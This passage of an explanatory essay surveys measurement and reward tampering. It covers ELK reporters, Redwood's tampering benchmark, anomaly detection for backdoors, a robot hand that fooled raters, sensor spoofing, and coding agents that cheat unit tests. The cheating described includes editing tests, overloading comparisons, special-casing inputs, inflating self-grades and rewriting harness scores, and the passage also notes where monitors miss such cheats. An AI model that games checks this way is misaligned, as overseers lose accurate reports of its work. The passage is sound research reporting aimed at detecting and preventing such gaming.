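A correct answer shows only that something with the key received the challenge and replied in time. It doesn't show that the tag is still inside the diamond, that the diamond is in the vault, or that anything else in the picture is real. A timely reply is also weak evidence of location. At 1,000 frames per second, light travels about 300 kilometres between frames, so a tag 100 kilometres away could answer through a relay before the next frame. The agent would still have to install the relay without missing a frame, which might be very hard.

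The self-destruct mechanism also needs its own sensor to detect a disturbance. If the agent can remove the tag without triggering this sensor, the key survives and the tag keeps giving correct answers. Cryptography protects the signal between the tag and the computer, but the link between the tag and the diamond is physical. Many outcomes that a designer might want from an AI, such as people's happiness, can't be tagged at all.

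### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues prefer to use what the predictor already represents. The predictor must somehow take hacking into account to predict a hacked camera's footage correctly, so they propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest reporter would let people reject a plan without understanding how it falsifies the footage.

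The difficulty is in training the reporter. People can supply reliable answers only for simple situations, where they understand what happened. Two very different reporters would give all the right answers in those situations:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer in human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

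When a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Because the training examples contain no such cases, training may produce either reporter. If people made mistakes in the examples, the human simulator would even have an advantage, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The footage is identical, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds. One strategy in the prize competition was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening.

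*Mechanistic anomaly detection* requires less than a full translation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as separating cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay from cases where it forecasts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Different parts of the footage normally fit together because they show the same real room, but in a fake they do so because someone designed them to. If these two causes leave different traces inside the predictor, a detector could flag the unusual one.

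### Prime numbers and their imitators

It might be impossible in practice to tell the two causes apart. ARC illustrates this with the *Fermat test* for prime numbers. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a, raise it to the power n and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

For n = 7 and a = 2, the calculation gives 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails and cannot be prime. Every prime passes for every a, and nearly all other numbers fail for some a.

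The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, composite numbers that pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence among its factors: no prime divides it twice, and subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime, by contrast, passes because it has no smaller factors.

In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a good camera picture, a prime to a real diamond and a Carmichael number to a fake. Carmichael numbers are so rare that a random search will almost never return one. But if someone asks for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes the test for every a, no prime qualifies, and a search that starts with the smallest numbers will return the Carmichael number 561. Similarly, a planner may produce a fake when a demanding task has few or no genuine solutions.

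Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which uses the fact that for a prime n above 2, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 give 1 when squared. For n = 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, which is neither 1 nor 560, yet 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. So 561 is not prime. But someone who has only the Fermat test has no obvious way to derive this one from it, and ARC notes that mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. Training might similarly produce an excellent predictor of camera footage without producing anything that can recognise a fake.

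ARC knows of no function for which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output but can't be told apart efficiently. It doesn't consider this strong evidence that none exists, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search for counterexamples. One ARC researcher guesses there is a 20 percent chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished in a sense that would rule out sensor tampering.

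If no efficient procedure can tell whether the camera is showing real people, training a reporter would also fail, because rewarding honesty can't produce a procedure that doesn't exist. Studying the predictor's internal workings would fail for the same reason. ARC considers such a predictor very strange, because in a sense it would not "know" whether the people were real. ARC therefore also suggests experiments to test whether AI systems understand enough to make the distinction.

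### Redwood Research's benchmark

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adapted the vault scenario into a test for language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which several measurements indicate whether something happened. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements to indicate success when the desired outcome has not occurred.

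| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Accuracy of predicting individual measurements (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond object in a list | Shine, hardness and a printed description | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | Bank website, call to the bank and transaction records | 0.92 |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of a modified version of the text | 0.84 |
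| Function correctness | A computer program is correct | Five to ten test cases | 0.77 |

AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In one example from the diamond dataset, a program removes the diamond but leaves a hard rock, which passes the hardness measurement. The program also rewrites the functions that report shine and print the description. Locking these functions would prevent the rewriting but not the substitution of the rock, which is external tampering that leaves the sensor intact. The dataset also contains decoys that match the diamond's shine or its printed description, so a combination of decoys could pass all three measurements even with every function locked.

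Each dataset has a *trusted set* of easy examples, in which every measurement is correct, and an *untrusted set*, in which some measurements may be false. An example where all the measurements indicate success is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not. The detector must score real positives higher than fake ones, and its training data does not include the true answers for untrusted examples.

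Roger and colleagues began with a language model that they had trained to predict the measurements. Most of their methods added a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* teaches the probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The hope is that it will also recognise tampering where all the measurements agree.
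- *Dirtiness probing* teaches the probe to separate trusted from untrusted positives, on the assumption that the fakes will look stranger than the rest.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains the probe on the trusted set. This is meant to make the probe use information about the outcome itself.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, instead of adding a probe to a finished model. It leaves certain untrusted examples out of this training so that the prediction is less likely to depend on signs of tampering.

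On the diamond dataset, four methods did better than the simple baselines, which trained the model only on trusted examples or trained it to predict all the measurements. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best on the stories and the text properties, but did worse than a probe trained on the true answers. No method beat the simplest baselines on function correctness, where even the measurements were hard to predict.

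The paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods came to the probe trained on true answers. Its summary describes them as close, but in its detailed results for the diamond dataset, all four fall well short. In a post on the same work, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood concludes that no method comes close to reliably matching training on the true answers.

The most successful method depends on failed tampering leaving evidence, such as the conflicting footage that results when an AI hacks only one of two cameras. If the AI hacks both perfectly, the footage doesn't reveal the tampering, and the detector must recognise what the successful and failed attempts have in common. In the text and function datasets, measurements can disagree without any tampering, so disagreement is poor evidence of it. An outsider's failed attack could also leave conflicting readings,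 even if the AI had protected the diamond.

These were fixed datasets, with no agent trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues expect that an agent in training would learn to avoid inconsistent measurements. The data could then contain plenty of complete fakes but few of the partial failures that the detector learns from. They suggest that people, or a model in a safer environment, could produce examples of partial tampering.

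A reader's review under Redwood's post questions how widely the approach applies, because most important tasks may not have several robust measurements. Roger and colleagues are more hopeful about tasks with concrete, short-term results, such as running a power plant. They accept that the approach would not detect an AI deliberately doing poor alignment research if people could recognise good research only once it had produced a complete solution.

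### Detection methods since 2023

In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Redwood soon connected its benchmark to OpenAI's work on the broader problem of training strong models with labels from weaker ones. In both cases, the labels are least reliable where the strong model can do something its supervisor doesn't understand.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct later result on the benchmark. Its method trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled examples, then encourages them to disagree confidently on the new examples where they already disagree most. In the vault, one classifier might learn "the diamond is present" and another "the sensors report a diamond". The method was competitive on Redwood's benchmark without using measurements from the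 untrusted set.

Someone still has to choose the right classifier. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few true labels from the new situations. For a vault, people could get these by occasionally going inside to inspect the diamond, as long as the AI could not influence what they found. Without such labels, disagreement between the classifiers could at least serve as a warning.

Anomaly detectors have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name from an "Alice-like" group and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned one from a "Bob-like" group. They trained the detectors on easy Alice questions, then tested whether they could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names.

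The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B, but the best on Llama 3.1 8B had only 0.79. Both had access to unlabelled test questions, which a detector that had to catch the first attempt at tampering would not have. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Detection was generally easier in an earlier version with only two names, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising the names.

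*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports stronger results on a different problem. Its method measures how far a model's behaviour on a new input can be attributed to trusted examples. The paper tests it mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and can activate with a trigger. On language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor. Detection also remained strong when attackers had disguised the model's internal activity well enough to defeat other methods.

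A vault AI would be a harder case than a backdoored model if its honest and dishonest plans relied on the same knowledge of cameras and thieves. An attacker adds a backdoor to a model that already works, so the backdoor behaviour may have little connection to the trusted examples. A plan to fake the camera picture might differ from an honest plan in only a few steps, and those steps could use skills that the AI also needs to protect the diamond.

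## Intact sensors deceived from outside: a robot hand and spoofed instruments

A simulated robot once misled people in a way similar to the hypothetical AI in the vault. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was learning to grasp objects while people judged its attempts on video. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

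### How the hand learned to hover

OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training agents without a hand-written reward function. The agent starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person sees two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program finds the reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. The person then compares more clips, mainly ones where the program is least sure which is better.

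This method needs few human judgments. In another task, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. A rater's mistakes therefore also affect much behaviour that nobody watches. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the paper behind the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked raters on other simulated-robot tasks to judge only events they saw in the clip. This keeps raters from guessing, but it also makes the reward depend on how things look.

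The robot moved only its own arm. It did not alter the video or the program that learned the reward function, and the camera showed the hand and the object where they were. The robot benefited from the way any single camera flattens a scene. Every point on a straight line out from the lens appears at the same spot in the picture, so a hand can cover the object from anywhere on the line between the lens and the object.

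Suppose the hand can stop at 20 distances along that line and can grip the object at only one of them. If the robot lines up its hand with the object, it will look roughly right at all 20 distances. A rater who can't tell hovering from grasping will pick each about half the time when comparing them, so the learned reward function will give them similar scores. She will prefer both to a clip of the hand waving elsewhere. Training then strengthens whichever rewarded behaviour the robot produces more often, and hovering is easier to produce.

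None of this requires a plan to deceive or any awareness of the rater. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, still count the case as deception because they define the word as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) also cites the hand as a case where an evaluator was wrong even though the AI may not have been strategic.

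In a 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues listed the robot hand as a real case of reward-input tampering. DeepMind (2020) uses the same hand as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended result. The two labels are compatible, since Everitt and colleagues treat reward-input tampering as a kind of gaming.

### Looking good and being good

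*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when people train an agent on their judgments but see only part of what it does. Let J be the true value of a policy and J_obs the value it appears to have to the people watching. The two are related by

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which people overestimate the policy and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Training favours the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy is truly worse than the best available one, it must have a larger gap between appearance and truth, so either E⁺ is larger or E⁻ is smaller.

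The paper calls the first result *deceptive inflation*. The hovering hand is an example because it looks successful but achieves nothing. The second is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some true value to correct an underestimate of its work. A robot that had grasped the object properly might waste time holding it up to the camera. The paper proves that at least one of the two must occur whenever the policy that looks best is worse than the best one.

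OpenAI corrected the robot by reducing E⁺. It added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could easily judge depth and see when the hand was too close to the camera. This gave the raters more information without locking anything. It also relied on people continuing to compare clips, because a reward function frozen before the change would have kept rewarding the hover. OpenAI presents the lines as a fix for this particular problem. It doesn't report how often the hand hovered or discuss whether the robot later found another misleading pose.

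### False satellites

Measuring instruments have weaknesses similar to those of the robot's human raters. Security researchers use the term *spoofing* for feeding an instrument a false version of the physical signal it measures. Satellite positioning is an easy target because the signals are weak when they reach the ground and their format is public. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If it locks on to imitations, it still calculates correctly but gets the wrong position.

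*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier demonstrations on smartphones and describes the phones as inherently susceptible to spoofing. In one experiment, researchers spoofed the phone giving a driver directions, and he ended up as much as 1 kilometre from his destination without realising anything was wrong.

They also describe an accident at a 2017 conference in Portland, where someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly. Many phones within about 10 metres locked on to the simulated satellites and showed the wrong date or time. An agent whose reward depended on one of those clocks could have gained reward just by standing nearby, like the household robot in the shower.

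Another of their examples is closer to a reward-seeking agent. A ride-share driver could raise the fare by spoofing his own phone so that it records a longer trip. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its positioning receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving. The driver needs no bug, because a phone that works perfectly can still record the false trip.

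One defence is to authenticate the signal. Galileo, the European satellite system, offers navigation messages that a receiver can check for forgery. According to *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025), receivers that make this check easily detect ordinary forgeries, but researchers have misled one with replayed signals. A replayed message passes the check because its content is genuine, but the receiver calculates its position from when the signal arrives. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) reports that the vast majority of receivers don't support authentication yet. Receivers can also look for oddities in the raw signal or compare their position with readings from motion sensors, although a false position that drifts slowly enough is harder to catch.

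### False reflections

A *lidar* measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses it sends out. Many self-driving vehicles use lidars to find obstacles. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* at a peer-reviewed security conference in 2025. They aimed lasers from the roadside at lidars on a moving car to try to hide a pedestrian from the software that interprets the lidar data. One of the lidars used *pulse fingerprinting*, which helps a sensor recognise its own pulses.

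| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting defence: attack success at 60 km/h | Same sensor: detection without attack | With fingerprinting: attack success at 60 km/h | Same sensor: detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |

The braking distance at this speed is 20 metres, not counting reaction time. For the first sensor, the result at 20–30 metres is clear, because the software always found the pedestrian when nobody interfered. The 50 percent for the second sensor is much harder to interpret, because its software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without the attack. The attack may therefore have contributed little.

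The figures come from four runs at each speed on a private road, with the pedestrian standing beside the lane. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle that was driving itself, at no more than 5 km/h for safety. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car without interference, but drove into the car under attack.

Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a preprint, reports that its attack caused position errors in 87.2 percent of cases on average across three localisation algorithms, compared with 22.8 percent for an earlier attack. The algorithms were the same for both attacks, so the success rate depends on the attacker's method as well as the weakness of the instrument. A low success rate for current attacks is therefore poor evidence that a sensor will resist future ones.

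Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and its use against spoofing is a side benefit. Sato and colleagues explain that it is hard to make much stronger because more elaborate fingerprints need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and using more of the available power for authentication shortens the sensor's range.

Even perfect fingerprinting would not detect an attack that uses mirrors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), another preprint, shows that ordinary mirrors can make objects appear or disappear in lidar data. A mirror reflects the sensor's own light, so the pulses pass a check on their origin. A robot that can move objects could do this without special equipment.

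Comparing the lidar with a camera or radar can help, because a false object may show up in only one of them. The vehicle must still choose which sensor to rely on, and sensors sometimes disagree even without an attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, finds that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only under further conditions, so the success rates above are not crash rates. These conditions include the vehicle relying mainly on the lidar when it combines sensor data, and the attack continuing without much interruption.

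### A signed picture of a screen

A camera can also sign its pictures, so that anyone who receives one can check where it came from and whether someone has changed it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes an unusually complete version. An authenticated sensor sends the image along a protected hardware path to a secure processor, which signs it with a key tied to the manufacturer. This protects nearly everything from the sensor inwards.

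Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Solutions to Deepfakes*, obtained such a signature for an AI-generated image by displaying the image on a surface and photographing it with a phone app that signs its pictures. The signature was valid because a camera had taken the photograph and nobody had edited it. They report one demonstration and no success rate, but the method worked without any malfunction in the app. A more secure camera would produce an equally valid signature unless it could recognise the screen.

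The app follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the standard covers only a file's history, not the truth of what it depicts. Most of the flaws they found are in the signing scheme. For instance, they could replace a picture's timestamp without detection, and one checking tool still accepted a camera certificate that Nikon had revoked. Fixing all of these flaws would not address the photograph of the screen. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about the written claims attached to a picture. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the claims since signing, but they may have been false from the start.

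Vilesov and colleagues recommend checking for depth, which is the information the robot's raters lacked. Small movements of a hand-held camera can reveal whether it is pointed at a solid scene or a flat surface. Two lenses are more reliable, because the camera can calculate distances by comparing their views. Polarisation or laser-ranging sensors would give a forger more to imitate, but each makes the camera more expensive.

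A camera that refused to sign flat scenes would also reject paintings, murals and documents. Vilesov and colleagues therefore suggest labelling each picture as flat or three-dimensional and letting the viewer judge whether the label fits. They expect that a determined forger could also fool a camera with two lenses, and compare the task to building a virtual-reality headset for it.

### Finding a route and choosing one

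The robot hand is evidence that training can find a way to deceive intact sensors from outside by itself. Nobody built the hovering pose into the task, whereas the bucket that made tomatoes look watered was a deliberate part of its environment. But this is one published case, in simulation, and the raters had a poor view of depth. It doesn't show how often training would find such a method when the observer is harder to fool.

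In the security studies, people chose the target, studied how it worked and set out to mislead it. They showed that instruments in good working order can be deceived from outside, and that some of these attacks are hard to prevent even when the designers know about them. The studies provide no evidence that an AI agent would look for such attacks, and an agent would also need the means to carry them out. The robot could already put its hand in front of the camera, whereas the lidar attack at 60 km/h required purpose-built equipment.

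In the later version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues give four examples of reward-input tampering and mark only one as real. In that example, people build increasingly realistic virtual-reality headsets, partly to fool their own reward functions into registering more interesting circumstances than their actual ones. The headset leaves the wearer's eyes and brain unchanged, but shows each eye a slightly different picture, which supplies the depth that a photograph on a screen lacks.

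A person wearing a virtual-reality headset isn't neglecting a task she was designed to do, and she can take the headset off. She also knows that the scene is false, so a reward based on her beliefs, like the one Hibbard proposed, would give her no reason to put it on. Yet people feel afraid at the edge of a virtual cliff even though they know they are standing on a carpet, which suggests that some human rewards and punishments depend on what people see, whether or not they believe it.

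## Language models scored by tests they cannot edit

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change them and run programs. It has no camera, and its evidence of success is usually the output of *unit tests*. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the designer expects. If every test passes, the people who assigned the work will probably assume the program is correct, and a training process may use the result as a reward.

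Most links in the diamond robot's observation channel have a counterpart here.

| Link in the diamond task | Counterpart for a coding agent | One way to get a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in the goal area | A program that does what its specification asks | Write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers |
| Sensor | The test file | Delete a failing test or change its expected answer |
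| Processing of the signal | The code that runs the tests and records the results | Overwrite the recorded result |
| Reward | The rule that turns results into a score | Edit the rule |

Making the test file read-only is like sealing the camera, and much easier. The designer can deny the agent write access to the file, or let it edit its own copy and use a clean one for scoring. But the agent must still be able to write the program being tested, just as the robot must be able to move things in the goal area that the camera records.

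### Tasks that no honest program can pass

It is usually hard to tell whether a coding agent passed its tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests to contradict the written specification. If the specification implies that f(2) is 4, the test in a "one-off" task requires 5 instead, while a "conflicting" task has one test that requires 4 and another that requires 5. The agents were told to follow the specification, to stop if they found a faulty test, and never to modify the tests. An agent that obeyed would score zero, so every pass counted as cheating.

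They built 349 tasks of each type from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, and 103 of each type from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. A language model altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers threw out any altered test that either the known correct solution or the unchanged program could pass. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

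In the main SWE-bench experiments, agents could edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50 percent of the time and o3 49 percent, and all eight models averaged 38 percent. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

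GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The model saw the tests in its instructions and sent back a function, with no tools for editing files. A second experiment with the same setup, which used the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks and varied only the instructions, shows that the inability to edit files does not explain the low rate.

| Instructions, all of which forbade modifying the tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
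|---|---|---|
| Implement the function according to the specification | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| The same, and stop and explain if a test is wrong; do not shape the code to fit the tests | 1% | 33% |

Although the tests were protected, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the tasks with one of the looser prompts. It had no file access and cheated by writing functions that gave contradictory answers to the same question. A few extra sentences of instruction almost eliminated cheating in one model but not in the other. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where looser instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 66 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50 to 55 percent.

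### What remains when the file is read-only

Zhong and colleagues found four ways of cheating, and only the first requires write access to the tests:

- *Modifying the tests.* Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty check so that its program would pass.
- *Overloading comparison operators.* A program can define what "equal" means for the objects it creates. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched both "custom_code" and "wrong_code".
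- *Recording extra state.* Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a program count how often the test called it and return a different answer the second time.
- *Special-casing.* GPT-4.1 wrote code that looked for a name used in the test and then returned the text that the test expected.

The researchers then compared three levels of access on SWE-bench. In the read-only condition, they restored the original tests before scoring.

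| Access to the tests | Ways of cheating still open | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write | All four | High rates, as above | None; this is the baseline |
| Read only | Operators, extra state, special-casing | Large reduction for Claude Opus 4.1, but other methods survive | Little or none |
| Hidden | Almost none, since the agent cannot see what to fake | Near zero | Performance falls |

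How much locking the tests helps depends on how a model tends to cheat. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79 percent of the successful cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 percent of their cheats, so over 42 percent of their cheats used a method other than modifying the tests. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models relied mostly on special-casing. These shares are approximate because another language model sorted the transcripts into categories. They also come from agents that could edit the tests, and an agent that cannot may turn to a method it would otherwise not have used.

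The overloaded operator shows that a test file is only part of the sensor. The test compares two values, but when one of them is an object from the agent's program, that program can define the comparison. An engineer could prevent this by having the program print its answer as plain text and comparing the text in a separate process. Starting a new process for every call would also defeat a simple call counter, unless the program could save a file between calls. Neither change would stop a program from recognising a test's input and printing the expected answer.

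Some agents readily edit tests but rarely take other shortcuts. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a coding agent with one file for its solution and another for the tests. When a neutral prompt allowed it to edit both, it took a shortcut in 593 of 3,040 attempts, or 19.5 percent. It edited the tests in 570 of these and used another method, such as hard-coding answers, in only 23. Under a prompt that simply described the tests as read-only, the shortcut rate was about 1 percent. Methods other than editing had accounted for 0.8 percent of attempts under the first prompt, so the agent showed little sign of switching to them. The drop is partly due to the first prompt's explicit permission to edit the tests.

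Hiding the tests prevents an agent from aiming at them, but it also removes information that an honest programmer would use. One compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses this split to detect cheating. The agent can read and edit a test script and a file of test cases, but a random 30 percent of the cases, up to ten, are kept in a hidden set that it doesn't know about. A program that has memorised the visible answers should fail the hidden cases. However, the hidden cases improved detection only minimally, while a language model acting as a judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Hidden cases can also flag an honest program that fails them because of a bug.

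### Giving the agent another way out

Some of the largest reductions in cheating in ImpossibleBench came from changes that did not protect the tests. In one experiment, agents could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the task immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The phrase gave agents an acceptable way to report a faulty test, but it also ended repeated failure and resubmission, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. Allowing repeated submissions did raise the average cheating rate, from 33 to 38 percent.

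*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) isolates the effect of guidance more carefully. Each of its tasks has four tests that agree with the specification and one that contradicts it. In every condition compared, the agent learns that reporting a conflict is acceptable. The conditions differ in whether it also learns that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave the contradictory test failing.

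Designers can also review what the agent did. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check transcripts for cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where the changes spread over several files. In one case, the task was to stop a database program from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 complied and described the change as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. Such a monitor is another observation channel, and its input includes the agent's own comments.

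### When the model writes its own grade

An agent that can overwrite its test results is similar to one that grades itself. Self-grading is a practical concern because several training methods use a model's assessments of its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a formal condition under which self-grading goes wrong and reports an experiment.

The agent's reward depends on its observation and lies between 0 and 1. An action counts as task-focused if it can affect the observation only by changing the state. Now suppose that:

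1. a manipulating action always gives an expected reward of 1;
2. no task-focused action gives an expected reward above some number r, which is less than 1;
3. the manipulating action is available in every state.

With γ again the weight on later rewards, an agent that manipulates at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − γ). This is the most that any agent could receive. An agent that does one step of honest work and then behaves optimally collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The first total exceeds the second by at least

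1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r,

which is greater than zero. The best policy is therefore to manipulate, however much or little the agent values the future. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, for example, constant manipulation is worth 10 and a single honest step first reduces this to 9.8.

The proof requires manipulation to be perfectly effective, always available and free of any penalty. A working lock on the grade removes the manipulating action, so manipulation is no longer always available. Manipulation could still be worthwhile under weaker conditions, but this proof would not show that.

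The experiment trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions. In *Control*, an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. In *Selfgrade*, the model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward. In *Honest*, the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure alone determined the reward.

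On the summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy on summaries reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade, compared with 0.55 in Honest. Since the two conditions used the same grading prompt, the difference of about 0.37 can be attributed to the grade's control over the reward. On film reviews, the gap in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

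The remaining 0.55 can be explained without assuming that the model had a motive. The outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which scores how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. A model that graded such a summary highly would appear overconfident.

Accuracy was low in Selfgrade, but that condition gave the models no reward for correct answers, so they had nothing to learn the task from. Mistral still answered 75 percent of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models inflate grades they control, but weaker evidence that they do so instead of working on the task.

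Ignoring the grade removes the immediate gain from inflating it. According to the paper, a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it recognised that people used them to decide whether to trust or deploy it.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A *harness* is the software around a language model that runs it, gives it tools, checks its output and keeps its records. Some experimental agents improve themselves by rewriting this software, testing the new version and keeping it if it scores better. If they can also rewrite the part that computes the score, they can change the tests as well as the program being tested.

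*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) defines *harness tampering* as a change that makes a new version of an agent look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a requirement such as keeping complete records or staying within authorised limits. In one example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless update replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving the score. The paper labels each case by the part of the process it affects (execution, evaluation, selection, recording, or passing material on to later versions) and by which of seven requirements it violates.

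They searched the published records of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents modify their workspaces but not their own harness. A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, examined the changes at each iteration.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings carried by the final best agent | Where findings concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
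| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable from the released records | Execution, 42% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 | Evaluation, 59% |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 | Recording, 30% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 | Execution, 41% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 | Evaluation, 38% |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Unlike in a single coding task, a false score here can lead the system to keep the version that produced it, and later versions then inherit the fault.

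The percentages count what the auditor flagged, not confirmed cases. To measure the auditor's reliability, Wang and colleagues inserted pairs of edits into real updates, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9 percent of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have about a 48 percent chance (1 − 0.937¹⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than ones designed to resemble tampering, so false alarms may be less common in practice. The true rates could be lower than the reported percentages because of false alarms, or higher because Luna misses about a quarter of harmful edits.

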